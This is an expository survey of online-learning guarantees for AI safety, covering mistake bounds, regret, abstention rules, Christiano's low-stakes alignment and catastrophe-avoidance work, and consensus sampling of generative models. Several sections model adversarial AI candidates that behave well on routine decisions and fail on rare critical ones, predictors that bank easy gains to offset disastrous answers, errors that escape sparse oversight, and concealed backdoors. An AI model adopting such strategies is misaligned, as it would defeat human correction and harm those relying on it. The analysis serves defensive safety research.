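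Bengio and colleagues consider the case where the true theory is absent. With independent data, the weight concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. But the closest theory overall may still be wrong about a rare kind of harm, and a cautious choice among such theories may not be cautious enough. Their open problems include finding bounds that require only partial explanations of the data, which might remove the need for any single theory that is right about everything.

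## The view that it is enough to do nearly as well as the best candidate

Agnostic learning does not require the pool to contain a true theory, and guarantees only that the system will do almost as well as the best candidate. Geneson, Li and Tang (2025), in *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps*, give the example of a neural network that predicts which advertisements people will click. Once the designers have fixed the architecture, no setting of the weights fits the clicks perfectly, so the aim is to find one that fits as well as possible.

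Christiano prefers guarantees of this kind for work on AI safety. In *Online guarantees and AI control* he compares a predictor with a chosen class of alternatives, such as all the strategies a living human could carry out, or all linear classifiers. The more familiar "batch" guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Christiano thinks it is more or less impossible to use rigorously, because the cases a system encounters after training normally come from a different distribution. An online guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, and he considers it almost as easy to obtain.

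### Halving the weight of a candidate that errs

In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) wanted a rule that still worked when every candidate sometimes errs, because the halving rule then eliminates them all. For yes-or-no questions and N candidates, their rule works as follows.

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights behind each answer, and output the answer with the larger total.
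3. When the true answer arrives, multiply the weight of every candidate that was wrong by a fixed factor β, for instance 1/2.

With β = 0 this is the halving rule. With β = 1/2, a short calculation bounds M, the number of mistakes, in terms of m, the number that the best candidate makes.

- When the system errs, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. That part loses half its weight, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of what it was. After M mistakes, the total is at most N × (3/4)^M.
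- The best candidate still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that.
- Hence (1/2)^m ≤ N × (3/4)^M. Taking logarithms gives M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3), or about 2.41 (m + log₂ N).

The second step replaces the appeal to a faithful member in the proof for halving. It needs no assumption about m, so the bound holds for every pool.

In the example with eight candidates, where the best one errs once in 1,000 requests, weighted majority would make at most nine mistakes, since 2.41 × (1 + 3) is about 9.6. The proof also covers the reviewer's four possible answers, because a correct answer that loses the vote cannot have more than half the weight. However, the reviewer would have to supply the correct answer to all 1,000 requests, whereas the unanimity rule made only four queries.

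The correct answer is so useful because it shows how every candidate would have done, including those the system did not follow. Christiano notes that when a system learns only the payoff of the option it tried, regret typically grows in proportion to the size of the pool, because the system has to try each candidate to find out whether it is good.

Littlestone and Warmuth also handle a trusted source whose behavior changes. In one variant, no weight can fall below a floor, so a candidate that did badly at first can recover quickly. If one candidate is good for the first stretch of questions and another for the next, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times the sum of the mistakes made by the best candidate in each stretch, plus log N for each stretch, with the constant applying to both terms.

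### Variants, random draws and the factor of two

A smaller penalty gives a better bound when the best candidate errs often. For a pool of 1,000 and β = 0.9, the same calculation gives a bound of about 2.05m + 135 mistakes. This is lower than the bound for β = 1/2 if m is 10,000 (about 20,700 mistakes against 24,100), but much higher if m is 10. No choice of β brings the multiplier of m below 2, and Cover's example of two constant candidates shows that no other deterministic rule can either.

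*On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1996) improves the other part of the bound with a method called binomial weighting. The designers fix in advance a limit m on the number of mistakes the best candidate will make. They replace each candidate with virtual variants, each of which gives the candidate's answers except on up to m occasions, when it gives the opposite answer. One variant of the best candidate reverses exactly that candidate's mistakes, so it is faithful. Applying the halving rule to the variants therefore limits the number of mistakes the system makes.

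There would be too many variants to list over a long run, but the system only has to count them. It also needs to remove variants only when it makes a mistake itself, so the reversals matter only on those occasions. The number of mistakes is then at most the largest whole number q for which

2^q ≤ N × (number of ways to choose at most m occasions out of q).

Suppose that N is 1,000 and the best candidate errs at most once. There are 1 + q ways to choose at most one of q occasions for its error, so the system's mistake bound is the largest q for which 2^q is no more than 1,000(1 + q). For q = 13, 2^q is 8,192, which is less than 14,000. For q = 14, it is 16,384, which is more than 15,000. The system therefore makes at most 13 mistakes, compared with a bound of 26 for weighted majority at β = 1/2.

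These are the approximate limits for a pool of 1,000:

| Mistakes of the best candidate | Weighted majority, β = 1/2 | Binomial weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 9 |
| 10 | 48 | 40 |
| 100 | 265 | 249 |

When the pool is very large compared with m, no deterministic rule can improve on binomial weighting by more than one mistake. But the method depends on choosing m correctly. If the best candidate makes more than m mistakes, the system can eliminate every variant, because even the weaker assumption that some candidate makes at most m mistakes is false. *Binomial Weighting* explains that a prior over the possible values of m removes the need to choose m in advance, but the factor of two remains, which the post calls "frustrating".

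Randomization removes the factor of two in the deterministic bound. For each question, Littlestone and Warmuth's randomized version draws one candidate with probability proportional to its weight and gives that candidate's answer. With a suitable β, the factor that multiplies a candidate's weight after a mistake, the expected rate of mistakes gets as close as one likes to the best candidate's. If the best of 1,000 candidates makes 10,000 mistakes, setting β to 0.96 gives an expected total of at most about 10,400. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best randomized rule always achieves half the limit for binomial weighting, plus a term of the order of that limit's square root. The paper points out that a factor of two is important because a randomized learner that is wrong 25 per cent of the time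 corresponds to a deterministic one that is wrong 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The improvement holds only if whoever picks the true answers cannot foresee the random draw. The random draw also has a safety drawback. If dangerous candidates hold 1 per cent of the weight, a majority vote can ignore them whenever the others agree, but a random draw follows one of them on one question in a hundred.

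### Infinite pools

All these bounds contain log N, which is infinite for an infinite pool. The Littlestone dimension replaces log N and is defined using a tree of questions. Each question has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, each leading to another question, for d levels. The pool shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some candidate gives the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the pool shatters.

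An opponent can walk down such a tree and declare each prediction wrong, which forces d mistakes while leaving some candidate with a perfect record. Littlestone proved in 1988 that if the pool contains a faithful member, a suitable deterministic rule never makes more than d mistakes, so the dimension is the best possible limit.

A tree of depth d has 2^d paths, and each path needs its own candidate, so a pool of N candidates has dimension at most log₂ N. The dimension can be much smaller. The pool of Sayedi and colleagues, in which each candidate predicts "yes" for one question of its own, has dimension 1 even if it is infinite, because a single "yes" identifies the candidate. But a simple pool can also have infinite dimension. Suppose each candidate predicts "yes" for all numbers at or above its own cutoff. With cutoffs 1 to 8, an opponent can ask about 4, then about 2 or 6, then about an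 odd number, and contradict three predictions. If the cutoff can be any real number, the opponent can keep splitting the remaining interval, so the number of mistakes has no limit even though one candidate is exactly right.

When no candidate is faithful, even a small dimension d no longer gives a fixed limit on mistakes. Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2009 that a randomized learner can keep its regret over T questions to about √(dT), apart from a logarithmic factor. Their construction resembles binomial weighting. The optimal rule for the faithful case disagrees with the best candidate at most d times when trained on that candidate's answers. They therefore create one virtual expert for each set of up to d rounds. Each expert follows the rule except on the rounds in its set, where it overrules it, and the learner takes a weighted vote of the experts.

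They also proved that every learner's regret is at least of the order of √(dT) in the worst case. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, cites this result as the reason for giving up on a finite number of errors here. Intuitively, if the true answers are coin tosses, every learner is wrong half of the time on average, but some candidate will have done better by luck. Filmus and colleagues credit a 2021 paper with closing the remaining gap, so that the best possible regret is of the order of d + √(dT).

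Their own result is tighter when the best candidate makes few mistakes. It replaces T, the number of questions, with m, the number of mistakes the best candidate makes. The best possible expected number of mistakes is then m plus a term of the order of √(md) + d, where d is the dimension of the pool. For a pool of dimension 10 and a million questions, √(dT) is about 3,200. If the best candidate errs 10,000 times, √(md) + d is about 330, ignoring constant factors. For deterministic learners, the leading term is 2m. Earlier work had given 4.82(m + d) and then 4.4035(m + d).

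Geneson and colleagues extend the bounds to questions with more than two possible answers. One of their bounds comes from restarting a rule that makes at most d mistakes when some candidate is faithful. If the rule makes d + 1 mistakes, the best candidate must have erred on at least one of those questions, and the system restarts the rule. If the best candidate makes m errors, there are at most m restarts, followed by at most d further mistakes, for a total of at most (d + 1)(m + 1) − 1. The eight candidates from the earlier example have a dimension of at most three, so the bound is seven mistakes, two fewer than for weighted majority. The bound is worse if the reviewer marks answers as wrong without giving the right one. With c possible answers, it is then of the order of (c ln c)d + cm, which matches the known lower bound up to a constant. This weaker feedback therefore multiplies the contribution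 of the best candidate's errors to the bound by about c.

Lu shows that the agnostic approach can work even for a pool of infinite dimension, as long as the pool is a countable union of classes with finite dimension. The regret against any candidate then depends on the dimension of the class it belongs to. The pool of all computer programs that answer yes or no is one such union. For any other pool, Lu proves that regret as a share of T may shrink arbitrarily slowly.

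### Ten thousand permitted errors

Suppose the best candidate errs on 1 per cent of a million decisions. A system with no regret makes 10,000 errors, and the weighted majority bound with β = 1/2 permits about 24,100 errors for a pool of 1,000 candidates. The bound does not restrict which decisions the errors fall on. If 100 of the million decisions could do serious damage, the system could get all 100 wrong and still make far fewer errors than the bound permits.

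Counting errors can favor a dangerous candidate, so the problem is more than a gap in the proof. Suppose a pool has two candidates. The careful candidate errs on 1 per cent of ordinary decisions but gets all 50 critical decisions right. The adversarial candidate gets every ordinary decision right and all 50 critical ones wrong. If about 20,000 ordinary decisions precede each critical one, the careful candidate makes about 200 errors before the first critical decision. With β = 1/2, its weight is by then about 2²⁰⁰ times smaller than the adversarial candidate's, so the system follows the adversarial candidate and errs. The adversarial candidate then loses half its weight, but this is too little to change the outcome at any of the other 49 critical decisions.

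The system makes about 50 mistakes, while the careful candidate makes 10,000. Measured by regret, this is an excellent result, because the adversarial candidate is the best in the pool and the system has matched it. Elimination would have done no better, because it would have removed the careful candidate at its first ordinary error.

Counting critical errors more heavily can loosen the guarantee, because regret bounds are often proportional to the difference between the best and the worst possible outcome. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* gives this as the reason extremely bad outcomes cause trouble for the standard models. If an ordinary mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a catastrophe as a loss of a billion, a regret of the order of √T over a million questions becomes 1,000 times a billion, which is enough for a thousand catastrophes.

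Christiano describes how a single predictor could exploit the same weakness. The predictor is guaranteed to do at least as well overall as any human, and it can also foresee some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it predicts the detail well, it gains a "point", which it can later use to offset a completely wrong prediction about something important. In log loss, a predictor that is certain of the answer gains one bit over a human who rates the detail as a coin toss. Giving the true answer to an important question a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten bits of loss, which about ten trivial successes offset. If 1 per cent of 100,000 daily questions concern such details, the predictor can make about 100 disastrous predictions a day and still match the human's total.

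A good record does not rule this out, because a system that has made 1,000 fewer mistakes than its bound allows could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. Christiano suggests strengthening the class of rivals to include modifications of the predictor itself, such as a human who can consult it. A human who used the predictor for trivia and ordinary judgment for important decisions would beat the predictor in the example, so a predictor that met the stronger guarantee could not behave this way. He calls this fix "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least", and he thinks the behavior is very unnatural for a predictor.

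### Errors that escape correction and errors that come once

In two other essays, Christiano describes two ways a small number of errors can do great harm. The first is that nobody corrects the error. *Handling adversarial errors* points out that the mathematics counts an error only when the learner receives feedback on it. If a human checks a random 1 per cent of decisions, then for each counted mistake there are, on average, 99 other bad decisions that nobody notices. A limit of ten mistakes therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

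The ratio can be much worse when the important cases are rare. Christiano's example is a system that answers whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check an answer, he asks the same question about each half of the range and tests whether the three answers are consistent. He then picks one half at random and repeats this until one number is left, which he checks by hand. Suppose the system's only mistake is to count 1 as prime. Its answer for the whole range is then wrong, but its answers are consistent with each other at every step. On average, the check reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts, so the system gives about 8,000 wrong answers before it receives a correction.

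Better-chosen feedback can help here. *Active learning for opaque predictors* considers a predictor that assigns 50 per cent probability to the intended model and 50 per cent to an adversarial one that differs from it in only a few situations. Feedback on any of those situations eliminates the adversarial model, so the task is to find such a situation quickly. This is Christiano's unsolved problem of choosing the day's query.

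In the other case, the correction arrives at once, but only after the harm is done. *Learning with catastrophes*, which Christiano first published in 2016, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A limit of one error does not rule out such an event.

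Christiano therefore compares the system with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. The system should do as well as that policy, and he measures its probability of catastrophe separately. During training, the system can consult a judge who recognizes catastrophic behavior, even in imagined situations. Before each real episode, the method searches for situations in which the system would act catastrophically and adds any it finds to the training data with a penalty. The method provably works if the search is exhaustive, but an exhaustive search takes exponential time. The practical substitute is an adversary trained to find such situations, and Christiano does not think this can work on its own.

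The new comparison brings back part of the assumption that agnostic learning had dropped. Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. Such a policy may make any number of ordinary mistakes, so the assumption is weaker than realizability, but it still needs justification. A commenter on the post calls it "somewhat strong". If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything computable, some environments will produce a catastrophe no matter what the system does.

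Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume all mistakes are recoverable. They replace the sum of payoffs with a product, where each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. An average payoff of 0.9999 looks very good in a sum, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 37 per cent over 10,000 rounds and less than one in 20,000 over 100,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their guarantees for pools that are easier to learn still depend on asking for help.

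### When a relative bound is enough

Christiano's reply to the problem of badly timed errors is to build systems that can survive a few of them. In *Handling adversarial errors* he imagines an AI that behaves strangely because it believes it is in a simulation that will end within minutes. Each time the simulation fails to end, the AI gives that belief less weight, so it can make this error only a limited number of times. But his argument assumes that the learner gives reasonable probability to not being in a simulation, or more generally that its training can find a model that behaves well throughout. If even the best candidate errs on 1 per cent of decisions forever, the errors keep accumulating, and a system that can survive 24 badly timed errors may not survive 24,000.

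For errors that can be put right, he makes a stronger claim. *Low stakes alignment* describes situations in which we care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. He defines three quantities:

- **ρ** is the most that a single decision can matter, if a well-behaved model makes all the later decisions.
- **k** is the delay before the system can learn from feedback, counted in decisions.
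- **T** is the total number of decisions.

The goal is a total utility within the order of ρk√T of what an aligned model, one that acts as its operators intend, would achieve. If the aligned model starts out making every decision and the actual system takes them over one at a time, each handover reduces total utility by at most ρ, and the sum of these losses is an ordinary regret. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 1,000,000 decisions, ρk√T is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. With a hundred times as many decisions, it falls to 0.01 per decision. This doesn't require a faithful predictor, and a change in the kind of question does only temporary damage because the system keeps learning from the new questions.

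A relative bound is therefore enough if the best candidate's error rate is tolerable and ρk is small compared with everything at stake. The reviewer's requests could meet both conditions if people can appeal against a wrong refusal and the reviewer's corrections reach the system within a day. The conditions fail if a single error can do irreversible harm, or if it can disable the correction process, even if it does little direct damage. Christiano therefore requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training quickly or to seize resources from people.

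The √T bound holds for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, when the loss function is convex, which it is not for neural networks. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold in practice, relative to the best model that training can find, and says he would change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise.

Low stakes alone do not make the situation safe if people cannot judge the decisions. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny pieces. An AI could still cause a great deal of trouble there if people did not understand what each piece was for, because reviewers would approve steps they should have stopped, and the system would learn from those approvals.

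## The view that the system should abstain when it cannot trust the pool

A relative bound permits as many errors as the best candidate makes, and some of those may be too harmful to accept. The system could instead abstain more often. Arbital describes the hoped-for system as one that predicts the human's answers where its predictions are reliable and asks the human everywhere else. If no candidate were faithful, such a system would ask more questions but still not give wrong answers.

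The unanimity rule does not reliably abstain when the pool cannot be trusted, because the surviving candidates can agree on a wrong answer. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes that KWIK's demand for accuracy in every output makes no sense without realizability. That demand must be relaxed. The learner can be allowed small errors in every answer, allowed a few outright mistakes, or penalized for each mistake and each abstention.

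### When every candidate is slightly off

In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) present a version of KWIK that allows the model a nonzero approximation error. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting, and one popular method is to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. They show that an efficient model learner in this agnostic sense still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but they find that learning can be "substantially slower", even for simple problems.

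The system can avoid the slowdown if it has a bound on the best candidate's error. Suppose the answers are numbers, the pool has N candidates, and the best one is never off by more than D. The system removes a candidate only when it is off by more than D, and queries only when two survivors differ by more than 2D. Otherwise it outputs the midpoint of the survivors' range. As in the realizable case, it makes at most N−1 queries. The midpoint is within D of the best candidate's answer, which is within D of the truth, so no output is off by more than 2D. The drawbacks are that this bound is twice the best candidate's and that the designers must know D. If they set it too low, the system may permanently discard the best candidate. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) calls elimination brittle because of this kind of mistake.

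Infinite pools can do much worse. For linear functions of n variables with no noise, Balsubramani gives a query count of n, because the answers to n independent questions determine the function. For straight lines through the origin, n is 1, so a single answer fixes the slope. Now suppose the truth differs from the best line by up to D, and the system's answers can be off by up to 3D.

1. The first question is x = 0.001, and the source answers 0. The best line could then have any slope from −1,000D to 1,000D.
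2. The next question is slightly more than 0.002. The best line's value there could be anywhere in a range slightly wider than −2D to 2D, and the truth could lie D beyond either end. No prediction is sure to be within 3D, so the system has to query. The source answers 0 again.
3. Each further question is slightly more than twice the last, and forces a query in the same way.

This gives ten queries between 0.001 and 1. Starting from 0.000001 gives 20, and since an opponent can start as close to zero as it likes, the number of queries has no limit. The small error in an early answer grows when the system extrapolates from it. If the first question had been x = 1, one query would have been enough for all the others, so the trouble comes from the order of the questions, which the system does not choose. Asking the same question again does not help either, because repetition averages out random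 noise, as in estimating the bias of a coin, but a misfit between the pool and the source is the same every time.

Reinforcement learning with an expert to consult shows a similar gap. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023), the learner can ask how well an action would turn out if the expert took over afterwards. If the expert's own policy is in the pool Π, the number of such queries is of the order of

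(A²H²/ε²) × log(|Π|/δ),

where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, ε the permitted shortfall and δ the permitted chance of failure. With δ at 1 per cent, going from a thousand policies to a million multiplies this number by only 1.6. If the expert's policy is missing, the paper sketches a proof that no method can do better in general than the pool's "spanning capacity", which measures how many different situations and actions its policies can reach. For a varied pool this can be vastly larger than the logarithm.

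The results are better when the questions come from a fixed distribution instead of an opponent. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives a method that needs no faithful candidate. If any algorithm can reach an error rate of the order of η with m queries, this one can do so with m × log N queries, up to a constant factor. For some pools and distributions, however, choosing the queries is little or no better than taking labels as they come. The guarantee also applies only to the error rate, so any particular answer may still be wrong.

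### Fewer abstentions in return for a few mistakes

An answer to a yes-or-no question cannot be slightly off, so the only way to relax the standard is to permit some mistakes. The rule of Sayedi and colleagues uses the size of the minority to decide whether to answer. With 1,024 candidates and one permitted mistake, it follows the majority when at most 32 candidates dissent and abstains otherwise. The rule assumes that the pool contains a faithful candidate, and it needs the source's answer on every round.

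Each abstention then removes more than 32 candidates, so the system can abstain at most 31 times before the first mistake. A mistake leaves at most 32 candidates, because only the dissenters were right. From then on the system answers only when the remaining candidates are unanimous, so it abstains at most 31 more times. The total is at most 62 abstentions. A finer choice of thresholds lowers this to the 45 or so in their bound.

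In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) work out the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for any given pool, again with the answer revealed on every round. They add a branch for abstention to the tree of questions that defines the Littlestone dimension. At each question, the opponent decides in advance which answer to reveal if the learner abstains, and it picks the one that eliminates fewer candidates. If the learner is allowed k mistakes, the extended dimension is the largest number of rounds on which the opponent can force a mistake or an abstention.

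Suppose four candidates each answer "yes" to every number up to their own cutoff, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The opponent asks about 2, then 3, then 4, and each time the learner abstains, reveals that the correct answer is "yes". Each answer removes one candidate, so a learner that may not err has to abstain three times. If it may err once, the dimension falls to 2. The optimal rule predicts whenever the remaining candidates agree. When they disagree, it abstains if it has no mistakes left, and otherwise makes the choice with the smallest worst-case remaining dimension.

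Zhang and Chaudhuri then replace the assumption of a faithful candidate with a weaker one, that the truth differs from some candidate on at most l questions. They prove that this hardly helps a system allowed only k mistakes, where k is less than l. A pool of one candidate is enough for the proof. If that candidate is wrong on a single question out of infinitely many and the system may make no mistakes, the system has to abstain on every new question, because any of them might be the exception. The opponent can delay the exception for as long as the system abstains, so no number of abstentions makes it safe to start predicting. With a larger l, the opponent contradicts each prediction until the system has made its k mistakes, after which the system again has to abstain indefinitely. Randomizing the predictions doesn't help.

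If the system may make at least l mistakes, the number of abstentions becomes finite again. As in binomial weighting, Zhang and Chaudhuri add variants with up to l answers reversed, one of which is faithful. For N candidates, the number of rounds with a mistake or an abstention is then at most

e(k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1 − l)),

where e is about 2.72. For a pool of 1,024 this gives the following limits on those rounds.

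| Permitted mistakes, k | Some candidate is faithful | Best candidate wrong on 1 question | Best candidate wrong on 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 44 | 5,567 | no limit |
| 2 | 18 | 260 | no limit |
| 5 | 10 | 65 | 16,701 |
| 10 | 10 | 59 | 94 |

The limits in the first column come from a tighter formula, so the columns differ partly because their estimates are not equally tight. The "no limit" entries, however, mark cases where a general guarantee is impossible, because pools exist on which every method fails.

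An infinite pool can require allowing the learner more mistakes. For some pools with Littlestone dimension d, the learner must be allowed l + d mistakes before any finite limit on abstentions is possible. With d = 10 and l = 1, the bound on abstentions is about 3 × 10¹¹ rounds if 11 mistakes are allowed, which is too large to be useful, but about 1,200 if 21 are allowed.

These results limit what abstention can achieve in general. If the best candidate errs on 10,000 of the questions that might come up, a system with a finite limit on its abstentions may also make 10,000 mistakes. The bound is again relative to the best candidate's mistakes. Abstention can reduce the extra mistakes the system makes while looking for the best candidate, but in the worst case it can't remove the best candidate's own. The designers also have to choose l in advance, and as with binomial weighting, the guarantee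 no longer holds if they set it too low.

### A price for each abstention

Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, assume nothing about how good the candidates are. A mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs c, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Each candidate is a pair, consisting of a predictor and a rule for when to abstain. On each question the system draws one pair at random, favoring those with low losses so far, and does what the pair prescribes. The guarantee limits the regret, which here is the system's expected total cost minus that of the best pair. Over T questions with K pairs it is at most

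√(2(c² + 1) × T × ln K).

For a million questions, a thousand pairs and c = 0.1, this is about 3,700 mistakes, or 3.7 per thousand questions.

The system sees the true answer only when it predicts. If it abstains, it learns the loss of the pairs that would also have abstained, which is always c, but not whether the other pairs would have been right. The algorithm compensates by dividing each loss it observes by the probability of observing it, so rare observations count for more. This setting suits a spoken-dialog assistant that asks the user to rephrase and so never finds out whether its first guess was right. A system that imitates a busy human has the opposite problem, since it sees the human's answer when it abstains and nothing when it predicts. The bound therefore does not directly apply to Christiano's problem.

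The penalty for abstaining also has to reflect how bad a mistake is, and a low penalty weakens the guarantee. Suppose a mistake is a thousand times worse than an abstention, so that c = 0.001, and that one of the thousand pairs always abstains. Over a million questions, that pair makes no mistakes and incurs a total penalty of 1,000. The permitted regret is still about 3,700, so the system could make some 4,700 mistakes without ever abstaining and still satisfy the bound. The permitted regret falls below the total penalty for always abstaining only after about 14 million questions, or about 14 trillion if a mistake is a million times worse than an abstention.

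Cortes and colleagues also analyze an infinite pool of smooth functions of d variables. The regret grows roughly as T^((d+1)/(d+2)), plus the number of questions on which the best pair is close to its threshold for abstaining. With ten variables the exponent is 11/12, so that first term grows only a little more slowly than T.

More recent work shows how much depends on when the learner sees the right answer. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) study yes-or-no prediction in which an adversary chooses the questions and the learner sees the right answer only after predicting "yes". A spam filter that predicts whether a message is legitimate works like this, because the user can flag spam that reaches the inbox but rarely checks the spam folder. The learner cannot abstain, but a "no" resembles an abstention that brings no information, except that a "no" can be a mistake.

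Even with a faithful candidate, the limit on mistakes then grows with the number of questions, T. For a deterministic learner and a pool of Littlestone dimension d, the limit is on the order of √(dT log T), and for some pools the learner can be made to err that often. With d = 10 and a million questions, the limit is about 12,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors, compared with ten when the learner sees every answer.

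Chase and Mehalel also prove mistake bounds that do not require a faithful candidate. Suppose the best candidate makes m mistakes on T questions. For the pools that they classify as hard but learnable, a deterministic learner makes on the order of √(mT) + √T mistakes, and a randomized learner makes on the order of m + √T. With m = 100 and a million questions, that is about 11,000 mistakes for the deterministic learner and 1,100 for the randomized one, again ignoring constants and logarithms. These bounds hold even for adversarial questions, but they limit only the number of mistakes, which could still fall on the questions that matter most.

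Their algorithm for the faithful case includes an idea that is also useful for abstention. Each time a surviving candidate predicts "yes" and the system answers "no", the algorithm records the disagreement and gives that candidate more weight. When the combined weight of the candidates predicting "yes" is large enough, the system also answers "yes" and learns which candidates were right. A single candidate that disagrees with the rest can therefore be tested after enough disagreements, which might never happen under a plain majority vote.

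### Three candidates that are each wrong a tenth of the time

A small example shows where abstention helps. Suppose three candidates answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions in random order, and each is wrong on 100 of them. Among other possibilities, their errors could never fall on the same question, could be independent, or could fall on exactly the same 100 questions.

The usual version of the unanimity rule removes every candidate that conflicts with the source, while the other version keeps all three candidates permanently and queries whenever they disagree.

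| Errors | All candidates kept: queries | All kept: wrong answers | With elimination: queries | With elimination: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 300 | 0 | 2 | about 99 |
| Independent | about 270 | about 1 | at most 2 | about 99 |
| Always coincide | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Eliminating candidates at their first error loses nearly all the benefit of having three. When the errors never coincide, the first disagreement comes after about three questions on average and the second about five questions later. One candidate then remains, and it errs on a tenth of the later questions with no other candidate to disagree with it. A system that relies on abstention to handle an unfaithful pool must therefore keep candidates after their first error, which means its queries are no longer limited to N−1. In the first row, it asks the human about 30 per cent of the questions indefinitely.

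When the errors never coincide, those queries are unnecessary, because a simple majority vote among the three would be right on all 1,000 questions. With independent errors, the majority would be wrong about 28 times, so 270 queries prevent about 27 mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. When the errors always coincide, neither voting nor abstaining makes any difference.

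The queries also give no information about whether the answers sent out without one are right. In the second row, all 270 queries fall on questions that divide the candidates, and the one wrong answer is among the other 730. Checking a random 1 per cent of the unanimous answers would find a shared error about once in 100,000 questions. In the third row, the same checks would find one shared error, on average, in the first 1,000 questions. That is soon enough to discover that the pool is bad, but about 99 other wrong answers would already have gone out.

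All these figures assume that the questions come in random order. An opponent who chooses the questions can make the independent pool do much worse by finding the one question in a thousand that all three candidates get wrong and asking others like it. The system would then be wrong every time and never abstain.

Abstention can prevent an error only if something marks the question as doubtful before the system answers. Disagreement among the candidates can do this, and so can a candidate's own abstention rule, as in the pairs of Cortes and colleagues. Either way, at least one member of the pool must behave differently on the question that the others get wrong. This is a much weaker requirement than realizability, because it can be a different member each time, and that member need not be right about anything else. If every member is confidently wrong in the same way, the only remaining protection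 is to query regardless of the candidates' predictions. Zhang and Chaudhuri's pool of one shows that a system that must never err would have to do this on every new question. Adversarial candidates have good reason to wait for a question on which all the others are also wrong.

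## The view that several partly safe candidates can replace one faithful one

Three candidates that err on different questions can offset one another's errors, as the last example showed, although none is reliable alone. Consensus sampling, a method for combining generative models, turns this idea into a guarantee. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume a pool of k models, of which some unknown s rarely produce an unsafe output on the prompt in question. The others may be hostile. No model has to be correct, and the scheme has no trusted source to match, answer queries or correct mistakes. When the system abstains, it gives no answer.

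The method is meant for harms that nobody can detect by looking at the output. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Adam Kalai (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, gives the examples of code with a concealed security hole and a cat picture with a secret message hidden in it. An honest model would almost never produce either by accident, so its risk, meaning its probability of giving an unsafe output, should be extremely small.

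### Answers that several models could have given

If one model proposes an answer that a second model would have given with about the same probability, returning that answer is defensible even if the first model is hostile. Many generative models can compute the probability of any output, and the algorithm uses these probabilities, together with the number s and a limit R on the number of attempts.

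1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest of these probabilities by the average of all k. Return y with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. Otherwise reject y and go back to step 1. After R rejections, abstain.

If k = 5, s = 3 and the models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, the three smallest average 0.0167 and all five average 0.02. The algorithm returns the answer with probability 0.83, the ratio of the two averages. If a hostile model gives a harmful output a probability of 0.5 and the other four each give it one in a million, the ratio is about one in 100,000.

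The rule also rejects a brilliant answer that only one model would have found. Kalai and colleagues accept this because that model may be the hostile one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted when it seemed the most elegant design available. Years later it turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

### Why hostile models cannot raise the risk

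The theorem shows that the system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof uses m(y), the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give to an output y.

- **One attempt.** The chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities. The chance of then accepting it is m(y) divided by that same average. The average cancels, so one attempt returns y with probability m(y).
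- **Unsafe outputs.** The chance that one attempt returns something unsafe is the sum of m(y) over all unsafe outputs. No group of s models can give y a lower average probability than m(y), so m(y) is at most the average over the safest s models. Adding up over the unsafe outputs, the risk of one attempt is at most the average risk of those s models.
- **All attempts.** The system makes at most R attempts, so its total risk is at most R times that average.

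A hostile model cannot raise m(y) by giving a harmful output a high probability if s other models give that output a low one. With k = 5, s = 3, R = 10 and a risk of one in a million for each of the three safe models, the system's risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other two models do.

Like a regret bound, the inequality holds for every pool. It also holds for every set of outputs someone might call unsafe, so the designers don't have to define "unsafe". The assumption about s is needed only to conclude that the risk is small. If all five models have a risk of 0.2, the bound is 10 × 0.2 = 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

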